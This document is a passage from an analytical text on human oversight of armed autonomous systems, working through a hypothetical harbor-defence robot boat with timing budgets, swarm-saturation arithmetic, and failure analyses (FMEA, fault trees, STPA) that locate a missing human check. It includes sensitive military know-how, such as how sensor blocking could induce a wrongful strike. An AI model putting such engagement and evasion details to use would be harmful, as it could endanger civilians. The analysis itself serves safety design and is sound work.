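The Dutch research organization TNO ran into this problem with a label when it compared ways of dividing work between naval operators and a fleet of uncrewed boats. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) started from an eight-level scale developed at NASA and built an interface for each of two levels. At level four, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the person selects one. At level six, "goal delegation", the person sets goals, and the software picks the best task and starts it. The person can intervene only after the task has begun.

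Two naval experts judged both interfaces in a scenario that began with little urgency and ended with an acute threat. They had no clear preference and saw strengths in each level depending on the situation. The researchers therefore designed a third arrangement that mixed the levels. The software collects and interprets the sensor data largely by itself, but the operator can call up the unfiltered picture. The software then ranks possible actions and explains the ranking, and the operator can overrule it or add another action. The boats carry out routine maneuvers by themselves, such as keeping clear of each other, but refer any escalatory or safety-critical decision to the operator.

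Two other experts judged the mixed arrangement, and van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that experts prefer different levels for different steps. This conclusion is plausible and fits the earlier experiments, in which people and software did best with separate parts of a job. But the study involved only four experts, none of whom compared all three arrangements, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. They acknowledge not having fully evaluated their claims for the mixed design, and warn that operators may lose track of who is in control when the boats can switch between modes.

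The misleading labels are a more serious problem. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe level four as keeping the human "in the loop", but the person has only a veto, because the software goes ahead with its own proposal if they don't select a task within a set time. In their mixed design, a "human-approved" action can likewise proceed either when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown ends. Mission planners can lock critical tasks into this mode, but a boat could still act without a response from the operator. A navy that ordered an armed boat with a "human-approved" firing mode could therefore receive one that fires after its operator has fainted. Removing the countdown for firing is an easy fix, but someone has to notice that it is needed.

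There is some evidence that automating the early stages of a mission can relieve a person who still makes the final decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots had to track, monitor and attack targets in a flight simulator. In one condition, they did everything by hand. In another, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. In a third, the computer also made the release decision. Tracking, which the pilots always did by hand, was significantly worse in the manual condition than in either of the others.

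### Who has the information

Interdependence analysis identifies who can make each decision and whose help they need. The computer scientist Matthew Johnson developed it as part of a method called coactive design. Its main tool is a color-coded table. Each row lists a task and the knowledge or ability it requires, and the columns show who could perform the task and who could support them. For a performer, green means able to do the task alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means in need of help, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means their help would make the work more efficient, yellow means it would make the work more reliable, orange means it is essential, and red means they cannot help. If the performer is yellow and every supporter is red, the task will sometimes fail and nobody can help.

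Drake and colleagues used such tables to plan a US Marine Corps mission in which a crewed aircraft launches an unarmed drone to look for targets. The drone can identify vehicles, but it may report two trucks as unknown when the pilots recognize them as friendly civilian trucks, so the pilots need to be able to correct the report before it goes up the chain of command. The drone can also recommend a weapon, but the aircraft's crew decide whether to fire.

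The tables also led to some less obvious requirements. The drone should hold back routine reports while the crew are busy but interrupt them if it detects a threat to the aircraft, so it needs information about what the crew are doing. Drake and colleagues did not test whether a team designed this way performs better; they had only planned a simulator experiment. They also did not evaluate the crew's mental workload, and they assumed that no hardware or software would fail.

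For the harbor boat, a simplified table might look like this.

| What the decision requires | Robot's software | Operator | Harbor master |
|---|---|---|---|
| The craft's speed, course and distance | Reliable | Slow and inexact | Can't help |
| Whether a man on deck holds a rifle or a fishing rod | Unreliable | Better, if the image is clear | Can't help |
| Whether the craft has a legitimate reason to hurry | Can't tell | Knows only if someone has said so | Usually knows |

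A designer who considers only the operator and the software can easily miss the last row. A pilot boat on its way to a ship in trouble looks much like an attacker on radar, and the operator can't tell them apart on the video. The operator could telephone the harbor master, but the call might take longer than the engagement, so it would be better for the harbor master to keep a list of expected movements on the operator's screen.

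### When both mistakes are irreversible

The robot can give warnings by itself while the operator has a veto. A mistaken warning annoys a yacht's crew, but the operator can silence the siren, and a late warning loses only a few seconds. Firing is much harder to assign because nobody can undo a mistaken shot, which could kill a family in a speedboat, or a late one, which could let a boat full of explosives reach a warship.

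When both mistakes are irreversible, the designer should consider which is more likely if the operator doesn't respond. Suppose 200 boats a year approach fast enough to set off the alarm, and one of them is an attacker. A robot that fired whenever the operator failed to respond would be wrong 199 times out of 200. An attack is more likely if the boat has ignored a siren and a radio call, but a crew with a loud engine and a broken radio might hear neither. In wartime, with the harbor closed to civilians, most boats that kept coming might be hostile, and holding fire would then be the more dangerous default.

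These odds can help in choosing a default, but they don't determine whether a particular attack is lawful. The commander still has to do everything feasible to verify the target, and waiting for a person to look at the video is clearly feasible in peacetime if there is time.

### One fast boat, then three

Suppose a craft approaches at 20 meters per second. The robot detects it at 3 kilometers and must deal with it before it comes within 500 meters. The craft covers those 2,500 meters in 125 seconds. The software takes 15 seconds to classify it, and the link to shore takes 5. The operator then needs 40 seconds to judge whether it is a threat and allows 30 seconds for warnings. These steps take 90 seconds, leaving 35 for a last look and the command to fire, so requiring the operator's consent is feasible.

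When three craft arrive together, the software can classify them all at once, but the operator has to judge them one after another, which takes 120 seconds. Adding 15 seconds for classification, 5 for the link and 30 for warning the last craft brings the total to 170 seconds, which is 45 seconds too long. Even two craft would take 130 seconds, so an operator who can handle one attacker comfortably would be late for the second.

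The table compares four remedies for the case of three craft.

| Remedy | Time needed | Time available | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operators, one for each craft | 90 s | 125 s | Two of them have nothing to do on most days |
| Detection at 3.9 km instead of 3 km | 170 s | 170 s | More innocent traffic in view, and a poorer image at first |
| One approval for the group, after 60 s of judgment | 110 s | 125 s | One of the craft may not belong to the group |
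| Veto for the operator | 170 s to judge all three | 125 s | The robot fires at craft that nobody has finished judging |

More operators are the safest remedy if they are available. Two would not be enough, because one of them would have to judge two craft and would finish five seconds late. The extra operators could do other work nearby, but they would have to reach their consoles within seconds and understand what they saw.

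Earlier detection avoids this problem. A radar on the breakwater could provide the extra 900 meters, but that would leave only just enough time, with none for a last look. The operator also needs a usable picture, and a camera that shows a rifle clearly at 1 kilometer may show only a smudge at 3.9 kilometers.

Group approval works well when the craft really are a group. If three identical boats leave the same beach together and keep formation, the operator can reasonably judge them together. But two smugglers and the police launch chasing them would also travel at the same speed in the same direction. The operator should be able to exclude one craft from the approval, and the approval should lapse for any craft that slows down or turns away. Otherwise the robot could fire at a crew that had obeyed the warning.

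The veto is the worst of the four in this harbor, because the craft still unjudged at the deadline are probably innocent. It might also require senior approval under US policy, because a boat with people aboard may not count as an object.

A cheaper improvement is to have the robot begin its warnings as soon as it has classified the craft, so that they overlap with the operator's judgment and take no extra time. A single craft then takes 60 seconds, two take 100 and three take 140. One operator can manage two attackers, and detection at 3.3 kilometers would be just enough for three. The designer could add a few hundred meters of radar range for a last look and still require the operator's consent for every shot. This would still fail against a large enough swarm. Five craft would take 220 seconds and require detection at 4.9 kilometers, so a navy that expected such attacks would need more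 operators or a different way to exercise control.

### Limits set before launch

A commander can also exercise control before a mission starts by limiting its target types, area and duration. Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that no weapon has unlimited autonomy, because people always set some of its boundaries. Operators of guns like the Phalanx set minimum and maximum values for a target's speed and angle of approach, and operators of loitering munitions program the kind of target.

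Limits like these apply only to what sensors can measure. Schraagen notes that close-in guns will also destroy friendly targets that match the criteria, and that a broad class of targets makes false matches more likely. If the harbor boat could attack anything that approached faster than 15 meters per second, it might attack the navy's own launch bringing a sick sailor ashore. A limit on the area would not help, because the launch would be in the same water as an attacker. A limit on duration would help if the commander knew when the launch was due.

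Choosing a role by type of target also assumes that the software can tell the types apart. In Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* (2011), the US Army psychologist John Hawley recalled that official policy in about 1985 was not to use the Patriot's automatic mode. The Army later accepted that mode for ballistic missiles, and kept doing so even after tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked.

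Limits on area and duration are easier to enforce, and a commander can estimate their effect. If two civilian boats an hour match the target criteria, a four-hour authorization exposes about eight of them to attack and a one-hour authorization about two. Halving the area would halve either number if the traffic is evenly spread. The commander could also test the proposed limits on a year of radar recordings. If 60 boats would have matched and none were attackers, the limits are too loose for a robot that fires without approval.

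Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes putting such limits into an "advance control directive", by analogy with the documents in which patients specify the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The proposal is meant for robots that act too fast for people to follow, so slowly that people stop paying attention, or out of contact. Commanders, lawyers and technical experts would work through simulated missions beforehand, slowing down fast decisions so that they could examine each one and speeding up slow missions. The directive would then record, among other things:

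- what the robot can do, and the conditions in which it works reliably;
- the missions and limits that the commander has authorized, with the commander's goals and tolerance of risk;
- the legal obligations that apply;
- which behavior the manufacturer is responsible for, and which the commander;
- what the robot must log for a later review.

An advance directive has an advantage over an approval button because the commander can think without a missile or a speedboat on the way. The medical analogy has two weaknesses. Patients accept risks for themselves, but the people near an armed robot have not agreed to any. Conditions around a robot can also change faster than a patient's wishes usually do, as when a yacht race fills an empty harbor within an hour. Devitt claims only that any autonomous weapon a state considers justified should have a directive, not that a directive would make every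 autonomous weapon acceptable.

### Command, or control over each attack

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a more far-reaching proposal, which is to replace meaningful human control with command as armies already practice it among people. The commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result to achieve and the risks to accept, and a subordinate, which under the proposal may be a robot, works out how to do it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives an enemy a radio link to jam, slows robots down, and doesn't match how armed forces assign responsibility.

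In a 2012 passage that Devitt quotes, the philosopher Peter Asaro sets a much stricter standard, requiring the person who verifies targets and starts an attack to have enough time to deliberate, to be trained and well informed, and to be accountable. A commander who has only set the purpose and limits of a mission doesn't meet that standard for a target that appears later.

The two positions have much in common. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control share: trained and informed operators, a means and enough time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and clear accountability. Their proposal also relies on training, testing and accountability. The positions differ on whether someone must be able to intervene in a particular action.

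Their only worked example is a fictional evacuation. An uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery, and the commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, any detour that would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to ask the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

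Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. Waiting could kill the soldier, while a 7 percent detour does little harm and the vehicle could turn back. The same rule would be unacceptable for the harbor boat. If it lost its link and chased a suspect craft 7 percent beyond its permitted area before opening fire, later approval could not undo a mistaken killing. Limits on where a robot can shoot therefore have to be absolute, even if it can sometimes treat limits on its route as flexible.

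The case for command is stronger when a robot must work for hours without contact, or when its only targets are missiles over empty sea. It is weak in the harbor, where the control room is a few kilometers away and the operator has time to judge each craft. A general instruction to keep attackers out doesn't help determine whether an approaching boat is an attacker. Hepworth and colleagues are right that some person always decides to deploy a weapon, so there is always someone to hold responsible, but that person may have had no chance to prevent a particular mistake.

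### Naming the person

The table gives one reasonable set of roles for the harbor boat in peacetime.

| Decision | Role | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Set the patrol area and hours | Limits before launch | Harbor defense commander |
| Follow the patrol route | Veto | Operator |
| Detect and track craft | Software alone, within the patrol area | Nobody during the patrol |
| Judge whether a craft is a threat | Software proposes, a person decides | Operator, with the harbor master's list |
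| Give warnings | Veto | Operator |
| Open fire | Consent | Operator |
| Cease fire | Anyone may order it, and the software may do it alone | Operator or commander |
| Fire again | New consent | Operator |

Stopping is the only decision that should never wait for approval. The robot should cease fire if the operator and the commander disagree about whether to continue, or if the craft stops or turns away.

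The operator has the authority to fire here because the operator has seen the video. Many navies would prefer to reserve that authority for a more senior officer, but the officer would then have to be briefed and watch the same video. If the briefing took 10 seconds and the viewing 20, the total for one craft would rise from 60 seconds to 90, even with automatic warnings. If the operator had to wait for each answer, the total for two craft would rise from 100 seconds to 160, and the second craft would get through.

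The duty list should give the operator's name, not just a job title, along with the hours of the watch and the name of a substitute who has had the same training and is close enough to take over. It should also include the operator's other tasks, because someone who is also answering the harbor radio and running two other patrol boats won't have the full 40 seconds for judgment.

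## Using failure analysis to find a missing human check

Even an operator with the full 40 seconds can't catch every mistake, because some mistakes happen before the robot boat leaves the dock. For example, someone else has already decided which vessels the boat's software will treat as friendly. A failure analysis is a structured search for ways a system can cause harm. Designers can use it to find places where a person should be checking something but nobody is. Engineers can do one before a system enters service, and investigators can do one after an accident, as they did after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

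### What the operator's approval prevents

Suppose the harbor boat's sensors pick up 2,000 harmless craft a year, and the software wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 of them hostile. If the boat attacked everything with that label, it would make two wrongful attacks a year. An operator with an independent camera view might catch 90 percent of the wrong labels, which would leave 0.2 wrongful attacks a year, or one every five years. An operator who sees only the label might catch 30 percent, perhaps because the time or place seems odd for an attack, which would leave 1.4 a year. Both operators are in the loop and have the same controls, but the one with the camera prevents three times as many wrongful attacks.

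Now suppose a technician copies the harbor master's schedule of expected vessels into the boat's software before each patrol. The software labels these vessels friendly, and the operator's screen shows the same list. Nobody checks the list. One morning the technician loads the previous day's list by mistake, and it leaves out a navy launch. The launch comes in fast, and its crew ignore the siren because they assume the robot will recognize their boat. The software labels the launch hostile. The operator can't find it on the list, and in poor light the video shows a gray boat full of armed men.

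The operator won't catch 90 percent of mistakes like this, because some of the operator's evidence comes from the wrong list. If the boat makes 300 patrols a year, the list might lack a vessel on six of them, and on two of those six the missing vessel might approach at speed. An operator who recognizes half of these vessels on the video would still approve one wrongful attack a year, five times the 0.2 that remain from the software's other mistakes.

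### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each part of a system and the ways it can fail, then trace the effect of each failure on the part, on the equipment around it, and on the whole system. They note how an operator would discover the failure and what the operator could do about it, and they rank the failures by severity. An extended version, FMECA, also considers how often each failure is likely to happen. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out this procedure for military equipment. A few rows for the harbor boat might look like this.

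| Failure | Effect | How the operator notices | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link drops | Gun stays locked | Alarm on the console | Send a crewed boat |
| Salt covers the camera lens | Craft are hard to identify | Blurred picture | Refuse consent |
| Video freezes | Operator judges an old picture | Only if the picture shows the time | Refuse consent |
| Gun's lock sticks open | Gun could fire without approval | No sign until it fires | Nothing in time |

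The last two columns are the most useful for judging the human role. The standard calls a failure "undetectable" if nothing makes the operator aware of it, and frozen video with no clock would be one example. The operator would then in good faith approve an attack on a craft that had already turned away. A clock on the picture would help, as would a lock that closes whenever the picture is more than a second old. The standard's term for the sticking lock is a single failure point, because no backup or alternative procedure makes up for it.

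FMEA can also show that a broken antenna puts harmless craft at more risk if the operator has only a veto. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA guide by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), shows why it helps to separate harmful failures from harmless ones. In its example, two amplifiers work side by side, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If either failure brought down the system, the risk would be about 2 in 1,000. But in 90 percent of failures the other amplifier carries on, so the risk from single failures is 2 in 10,000.

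An analyst using FMEA would probably not identify the friendly list as a problem, because the file loads, the software reads it correctly, and no part breaks. The 1980 standard explicitly excludes software. Later guidance extends the method to software and people, but analysts still usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss two minor faults that are dangerous together.

The form also has a column for what the operator can do, and an analyst can easily write "operator refuses consent" there without asking whether the operator would know enough to refuse. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that an analysis is futile if it becomes just filling out forms. The standard itself says that probably the greatest criticism of FMECA was its limited use in improving designs, which it attributes mainly to analysts working too late or in isolation from the designers.

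### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one precisely described harm, finds its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stops at events that need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. The tree can include human errors as well as broken parts.

For the harbor boat, the harm might be "the boat fires at a harmless craft". This happens if either of the following is true:

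- The gun fires without approval.
- The software labels the craft hostile AND the operator accepts the label.
  - The software may do so because it misreads the video OR because the craft is missing from the friendly list.
  - The operator may do so because the picture is blurred OR there is too little time OR the screen doesn't show that the craft is expected.

The AND gate offers less protection than it seems to. The software and the operator both have to be wrong for the attack to happen, but the incomplete list can cause both errors. It causes the wrong label and removes the evidence that would have made the operator doubt it. If the operator relies on the list, one copying mistake is enough to cause the attack.

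Analysts look for such weaknesses by finding the tree's minimal cut sets, which IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. Here, a wrong label is a cut set by itself, which the operator's approval should prevent.

A calculation that ignores shared causes can greatly underestimate the chance of failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three backup components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If 1 percent of failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing flaw, the chance is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The same problem would arise with a second and a third approver if they all consulted the same list.

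A fault tree also shows the risk an approval step adds. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare two trees for a pipe with two valves in a row. An unwanted flow has to get past both valves, but either valve can block a wanted flow by itself. In the same way, the boat attacks a harmless craft only if the software and the operator are both wrong, but an attacker gets through if either of them misses it. An analyst who draws only the tree for attacks on harmless craft will think that every extra approver makes the harbor safer.

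Under the handbook's "No Miracles Rule," an analyst may not assume that a lucky breakdown will interrupt a chain of faults. If something in the chain would normally block the harm, the analyst has to state how it fails. This helps with human checks because it makes it harder to list an operator as a safeguard without explaining how the operator could fail.

But the tree contains only the harms somebody chose to analyze and the causes they thought of. An analyst who stopped at "software labels the craft hostile" would not trace that label back to the list. Probabilities for human errors are also much less reliable than those for valve failures, because a person's error rate depends on the picture they see, the time of day and what else is happening.

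### STPA and its four kinds of unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the commands that are supposed to keep a system safe, and it can find dangers even when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot on a planned test who aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile, as instructed. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. Nothing had broken, but the pilot didn't know what the command would do.

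The method has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands they send and the information they get back.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a person or machine might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

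In the third step, analysts consider four kinds of unsafe command. The table applies them to two people in the harbor.

| Kind of unsafe command | Operator approves firing | Technician loads the friendly list |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | An attacker gets through | The boat leaves without a list |
| Given when it causes danger | The target is a fishing boat | The list omits a navy launch or includes a stolen boat |
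| Too early, too late or out of order | Approval comes before the craft can respond to a warning | The harbor master changes the schedule after the technician has copied it |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Approval still applies after the craft turns away | Yesterday's list stays in use today |

The last column points to the missing check. The technician can make all four kinds of mistake, and the diagram from the second step would include nobody who receives the finished list and can send it back.

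In the fourth step, analysts examine what people know. Leveson and Thomas list several reasons a person may be wrong about the situation. The information may be incorrect, it may be correct but misread or ignored, it may arrive late or not at all, or the design may never have provided it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, adds errors in outside information such as procedures and instructions. The friendly list is outside information of this kind.

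This step can prevent analysts from blaming an operator too quickly. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software didn't reproduce the dip, so the pilots kept braking harder and longer than they needed to. An investigator could have blamed the pilots for stamping on the pedals, but the best solution was to provide the missing feedback.

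Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) include a deadlier possibility in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, which adapts STPA for cyberattacks. An armed drone's sensors show that the target area is clear, so the operator orders it to fire, but friendly troops are in the area. An enemy could cause this just by blocking the sensor data. The operator's decision would be reasonable given what was on the screen, so more training in judgment wouldn't help much.

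Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so this claim needs support from people with less at stake. Leveson and Thomas also say that the list of four kinds of unsafe command is provably complete. Even if it is, an analysis can still be incomplete, because the analyst can leave out a command or a cause.

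An analyst who leaves the technician out of the diagram will never examine how the list is loaded. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, suggest questions that reduce this risk. For each function, the analyst asks what information the operator needs, where it comes from, and what else could influence the action. The harbor operator needs to know which vessels to expect, and gets this from a screen that displays a file supplied by the technician. Carter and colleagues also bring commanders, operators, designers and maintenance technicians together before anyone draws the diagram, and a technician in that meeting might mention the list.

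STPA takes time, and it does not show how likely each scenario is. In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) needed 54 hours to model a single case, an uncrewed aircraft accompanying a crewed one. That is a modest amount of time for a weapon program but a lot for a unit that changes its procedures every week. A designer would still need something like the harbor calculation to decide which of the many scenarios to deal with first.

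### Paired decision loops

Another approach is to look at each exchange between the person and the machine. In 2022 LaMonica and colleagues described the two as OODA loops (observe, orient, decide, act) that run side by side, possibly at very different speeds, and pass information to each other. The harbor boat's software may update its picture several times a second, so it could change a craft's label many times in the 40 seconds the operator takes to judge that craft.

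Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, turn this picture into a method for finding failures early in the design. They draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes, then mark every exchange, meaning every place where one observes an action by the other. For each exchange, they adapt a general list of possible failures to the system. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

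When listing failures, analysts ask whether the machine's output is accurate enough, whether its mistakes are concentrated in certain cases, and whether it changes when the same input is repeated or changed slightly. They ask whether the output includes a measure of uncertainty, and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly in unfamiliar conditions. They also consider whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, use it for the wrong purpose, or ignore it.

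Larwood and colleagues use an invented air traffic control system as their worked example. A pilot asks to make an unplanned landing, and an AI system recommends where to fit the aircraft into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use another plan. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

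In one of the failures they trace, the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation, loses time and gets no benefit from it. If this happens often, the controller may start ignoring all recommendations, including good ones, or following them without understanding them. Tracing back, they find two possible causes. The data may be at the edge of what the designers prepared the system for, or small changes in the data may keep altering the recommended sequence. The causes and the controller's response need different remedies. Engineers could widen the range of conditions the system can handle, while supervisors could look for controllers who accept an unusually high or low share of recommendations.

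The same trace works in the harbor. The software's "hostile" label feeds into the operator's decision. The radar, the camera and the friendly list are upstream of the label, and tracing the list further back leads to the technician. An analyst would also notice if the label kept switching between "hostile" and "unknown" as a score moved around 50 percent. Keeping the "hostile" label until the score fell to 40 percent would steady the operator's display, but a wrong label would also last longer.

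The air traffic example illustrates the method, but Larwood and colleagues do not test whether analysts find more problems with it than with STPA. They give no fixed procedure for the tracing step because that step depends on the system. They also intend the method to supplement ordinary human-factors and safety work.

### Teams of drone operators

When several people share control of the same robots, each may misunderstand what the others are doing. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) shows that two people who can each give or withhold two commands have 16 possible combinations of action, and three people with three commands each have 512. Some combinations are dangerous even though each person's action seems sensible, such as when two operators each leave a drone for the other to control.

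An extension called STPA-Coordination deals with this problem. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a five-day course for drone operators at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The operators spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They managed up to three drones and alternated between two jobs. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched for results, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries.

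The researchers used voice recordings, system messages, instructors' notes and debriefings to look for failures in nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability. They found three main problems:

- Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, particularly when they were switching jobs, and this delayed some tasks.
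- Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed operators, who then missed other signs or responded late.
- Operators were unsure which sensor a drone would give priority to and whether it would continue a task.

A human check can disappear even while everyone remains at their console. An operator who thinks a colleague has the authority to stop a drone may leave the decision to that colleague, and an operator with too many alerts may miss the one that matters. Stensrud and colleagues recommend clearer signs of authority on the display, better filtering of alerts, and training in which the scenario keeps changing.

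The evidence is limited. The study analyzed reconnaissance flights, not attacks, and focused on two sessions on one day in February 2024. Strong winds interrupted one of them. The study doesn't report how often each problem occurred. It reports that its changes improved coordination but gives no before-and-after measurements. It shows that STPA-Coordination can organize observations of a real team, but not that the method makes the team safer.

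### The sign of a missing oversight point

An oversight point is missing if there is a path to harm on which no single person has the information, the authority and the time to stop it. It is still missing if one person knows about the danger, another has the authority to act, and a third has the time. The table applies this test to the path that begins with the incomplete list.

| Person | Information | Authority | Time |
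|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | No: doesn't know that the schedule is out of date | No: can't delay the patrol | Yes |
| Harbor master | Partly: knows about the launch but never sees the loaded list | No: can't delay the patrol | Yes |
| Harbor defense commander | No: sees neither the schedule nor the list | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | No: has the same incomplete list | Yes | No: a phone call takes too long |

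None of the four people involved can stop the mistake. Designers could easily overlook this because each person has at least one "yes" and the operator must approve each shot.

Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the position of a check matters because the damage a malfunctioning system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how much time passes before a person can correct it. Scharre regards a person who approves each attack as a natural fail-safe who can stop the weapon before it repeats a mistake. This is a good argument for having the harbor operator approve each shot, since the operator would presumably refuse further shots after seeing sailors in navy uniform in the water. But this check comes too late for the first boat. The list was wrong from the moment the technician loaded it, perhaps three hours earlier, and if five robots use the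 same list, all five could make the same mistake.

The remedy is to put a person at that earlier point. Before each patrol, the harbor master could compare the list in the boat's software with the current schedule, with the authority to keep the boat in port until they match. One person would then have the information, authority and time to act on a mismatch. The harbor master would also have to approve any later changes, or the list could go out of date during the patrol.

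Suppose the harbor master catches 90 percent of the omissions. The table shows the expected number of wrongful attacks a year.

| Arrangement | From the software's other mistakes | From the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with a camera | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Operator with a better camera, who catches 95% of the software's other mistakes | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Operator with the original camera, plus the harbor master's check | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

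The better camera halves the kind of attack that most people would think of first, but barely changes the total number of attacks. It might also help the operator recognize a few more navy launches, which the table doesn't include. The numbers are invented, but a real navy could estimate its own by comparing a few months of loaded lists with the harbor's records.

The earlier check also deals with a mistake that the operator can't catch by refusing consent. If the list includes a police launch stolen last week, the software will label it friendly and never send the operator a request for permission to fire. The operator might notice the launch on the video, but probably wouldn't be looking.

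### What another check costs

The harbor master's check might take ten minutes per patrol, or 50 hours over 300 patrols, but it happens before the boat leaves, so it doesn't delay an engagement. Requiring a second approver at the moment of firing would be much riskier, because even a short briefing for that person could let the second of two attackers through.

An approval step can also delay action indefinitely. Kopeikin and colleagues describe a fleet of drones whose software proposes plans for an operator to approve. If the software updates the plan too often, the operator never finishes reviewing it and eventually approves a plan that no longer suits the mission. This would happen every time if the software produced a new plan every 30 seconds and a review took 40. The software could keep the plan unchanged during the review and interrupt only for a change that affects safety.

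Each extra check adds work and may take attention from a more important task. An operator who has to confirm every course correction, warning and new radar contact will have less attention left for the decision to fire. Designers who add a check should therefore consider whether they can remove another that rarely catches anything.

Diffused responsibility is the hardest drawback to notice. Leveson and Thomas point out that when several people control the same process in parallel, each may make assumptions about what the others will do. In the harbor, where two labels a year are wrong, a careful operator who catches 90 percent of them leaves 0.2 wrongful attacks a year. A second, independent operator who is just as careful would reduce this to 0.02. But suppose the first operator relaxes because someone else will look, and catches only 70 percent. If the second trusts the first and catches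 only 30 percent of what remains, they leave 0.42, more than twice as many as the careful operator alone.

A second approver also makes it more likely that a real attacker gets through. If each operator wrongly refuses 5 percent of justified attacks and both must agree, they will refuse nearly 10 percent. A chain of command makes it clearer who is responsible but slows the response. Leveson and Thomas note that it can be better to let several people abort an operation without asking a superior. In the harbor, the second person could be allowed to stop an attack without having to approve it. This avoids waiting for a second approval, although each person might still expect the other to stop the attack.

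### When a technical barrier is better

An automatic safeguard can sometimes fill the gap left by a missing check without adding a person. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a guide to using STPA for machine-learning systems, proposes an automatic warning for pilots who may not check distances reliably. A technical barrier goes further and blocks the dangerous action. It is usually the better choice when sensors can measure the danger reliably, the rule has few exceptions, and a person would be too slow or have nothing to add.

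*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a planned flight test with such a barrier. A neural network would fly one aircraft into formation beside another flown by a human pilot. A separate program would check each of the network's commands against limits on position and distance, let safe commands through, and replace unsafe ones with the closest safe alternative. The program must intervene before the aircraft reaches a limit, because an aircraft still at an allowed distance may already be closing too fast to avoid a collision. The test aircraft would also have a second set of automatic limits, which switch off the experimental controls, and a safety pilot on board who could take over at any time.

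The harbor boat could use a similar barrier to keep its gun from firing toward the ferry terminal. The operator may be concentrating on the attacker and forget what is behind it, but software can use the boat's position and the gun's direction to check this before every shot. The barrier would depend on navigation, because a metal stop on the gun mount couldn't adjust when the boat turns. The gun should stay locked if the software can't determine the boat's position.

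Barriers can fail in situations that their designers didn't foresee. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software prevented pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it would be dangerous. The aircraft landed on a very wet runway, and its wheels slid on the water instead of spinning. The software didn't register the landing, so the pilots couldn't use reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The harbor boat's barrier could stop the operator from shooting at a real attacker in front of the terminal. A navy might accept that risk to protect the passengers. If it provides an override instead, someone again needs the information, authority and time to use it well.

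A software barrier could also do part of the harbor master's job by comparing the loaded list with the current schedule and keeping the boat in port if they differed. It would catch yesterday's list more reliably than a tired person. But it wouldn't detect a launch that nobody had entered in the schedule, so the harbor master would still have to confirm that the schedule was complete.

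## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

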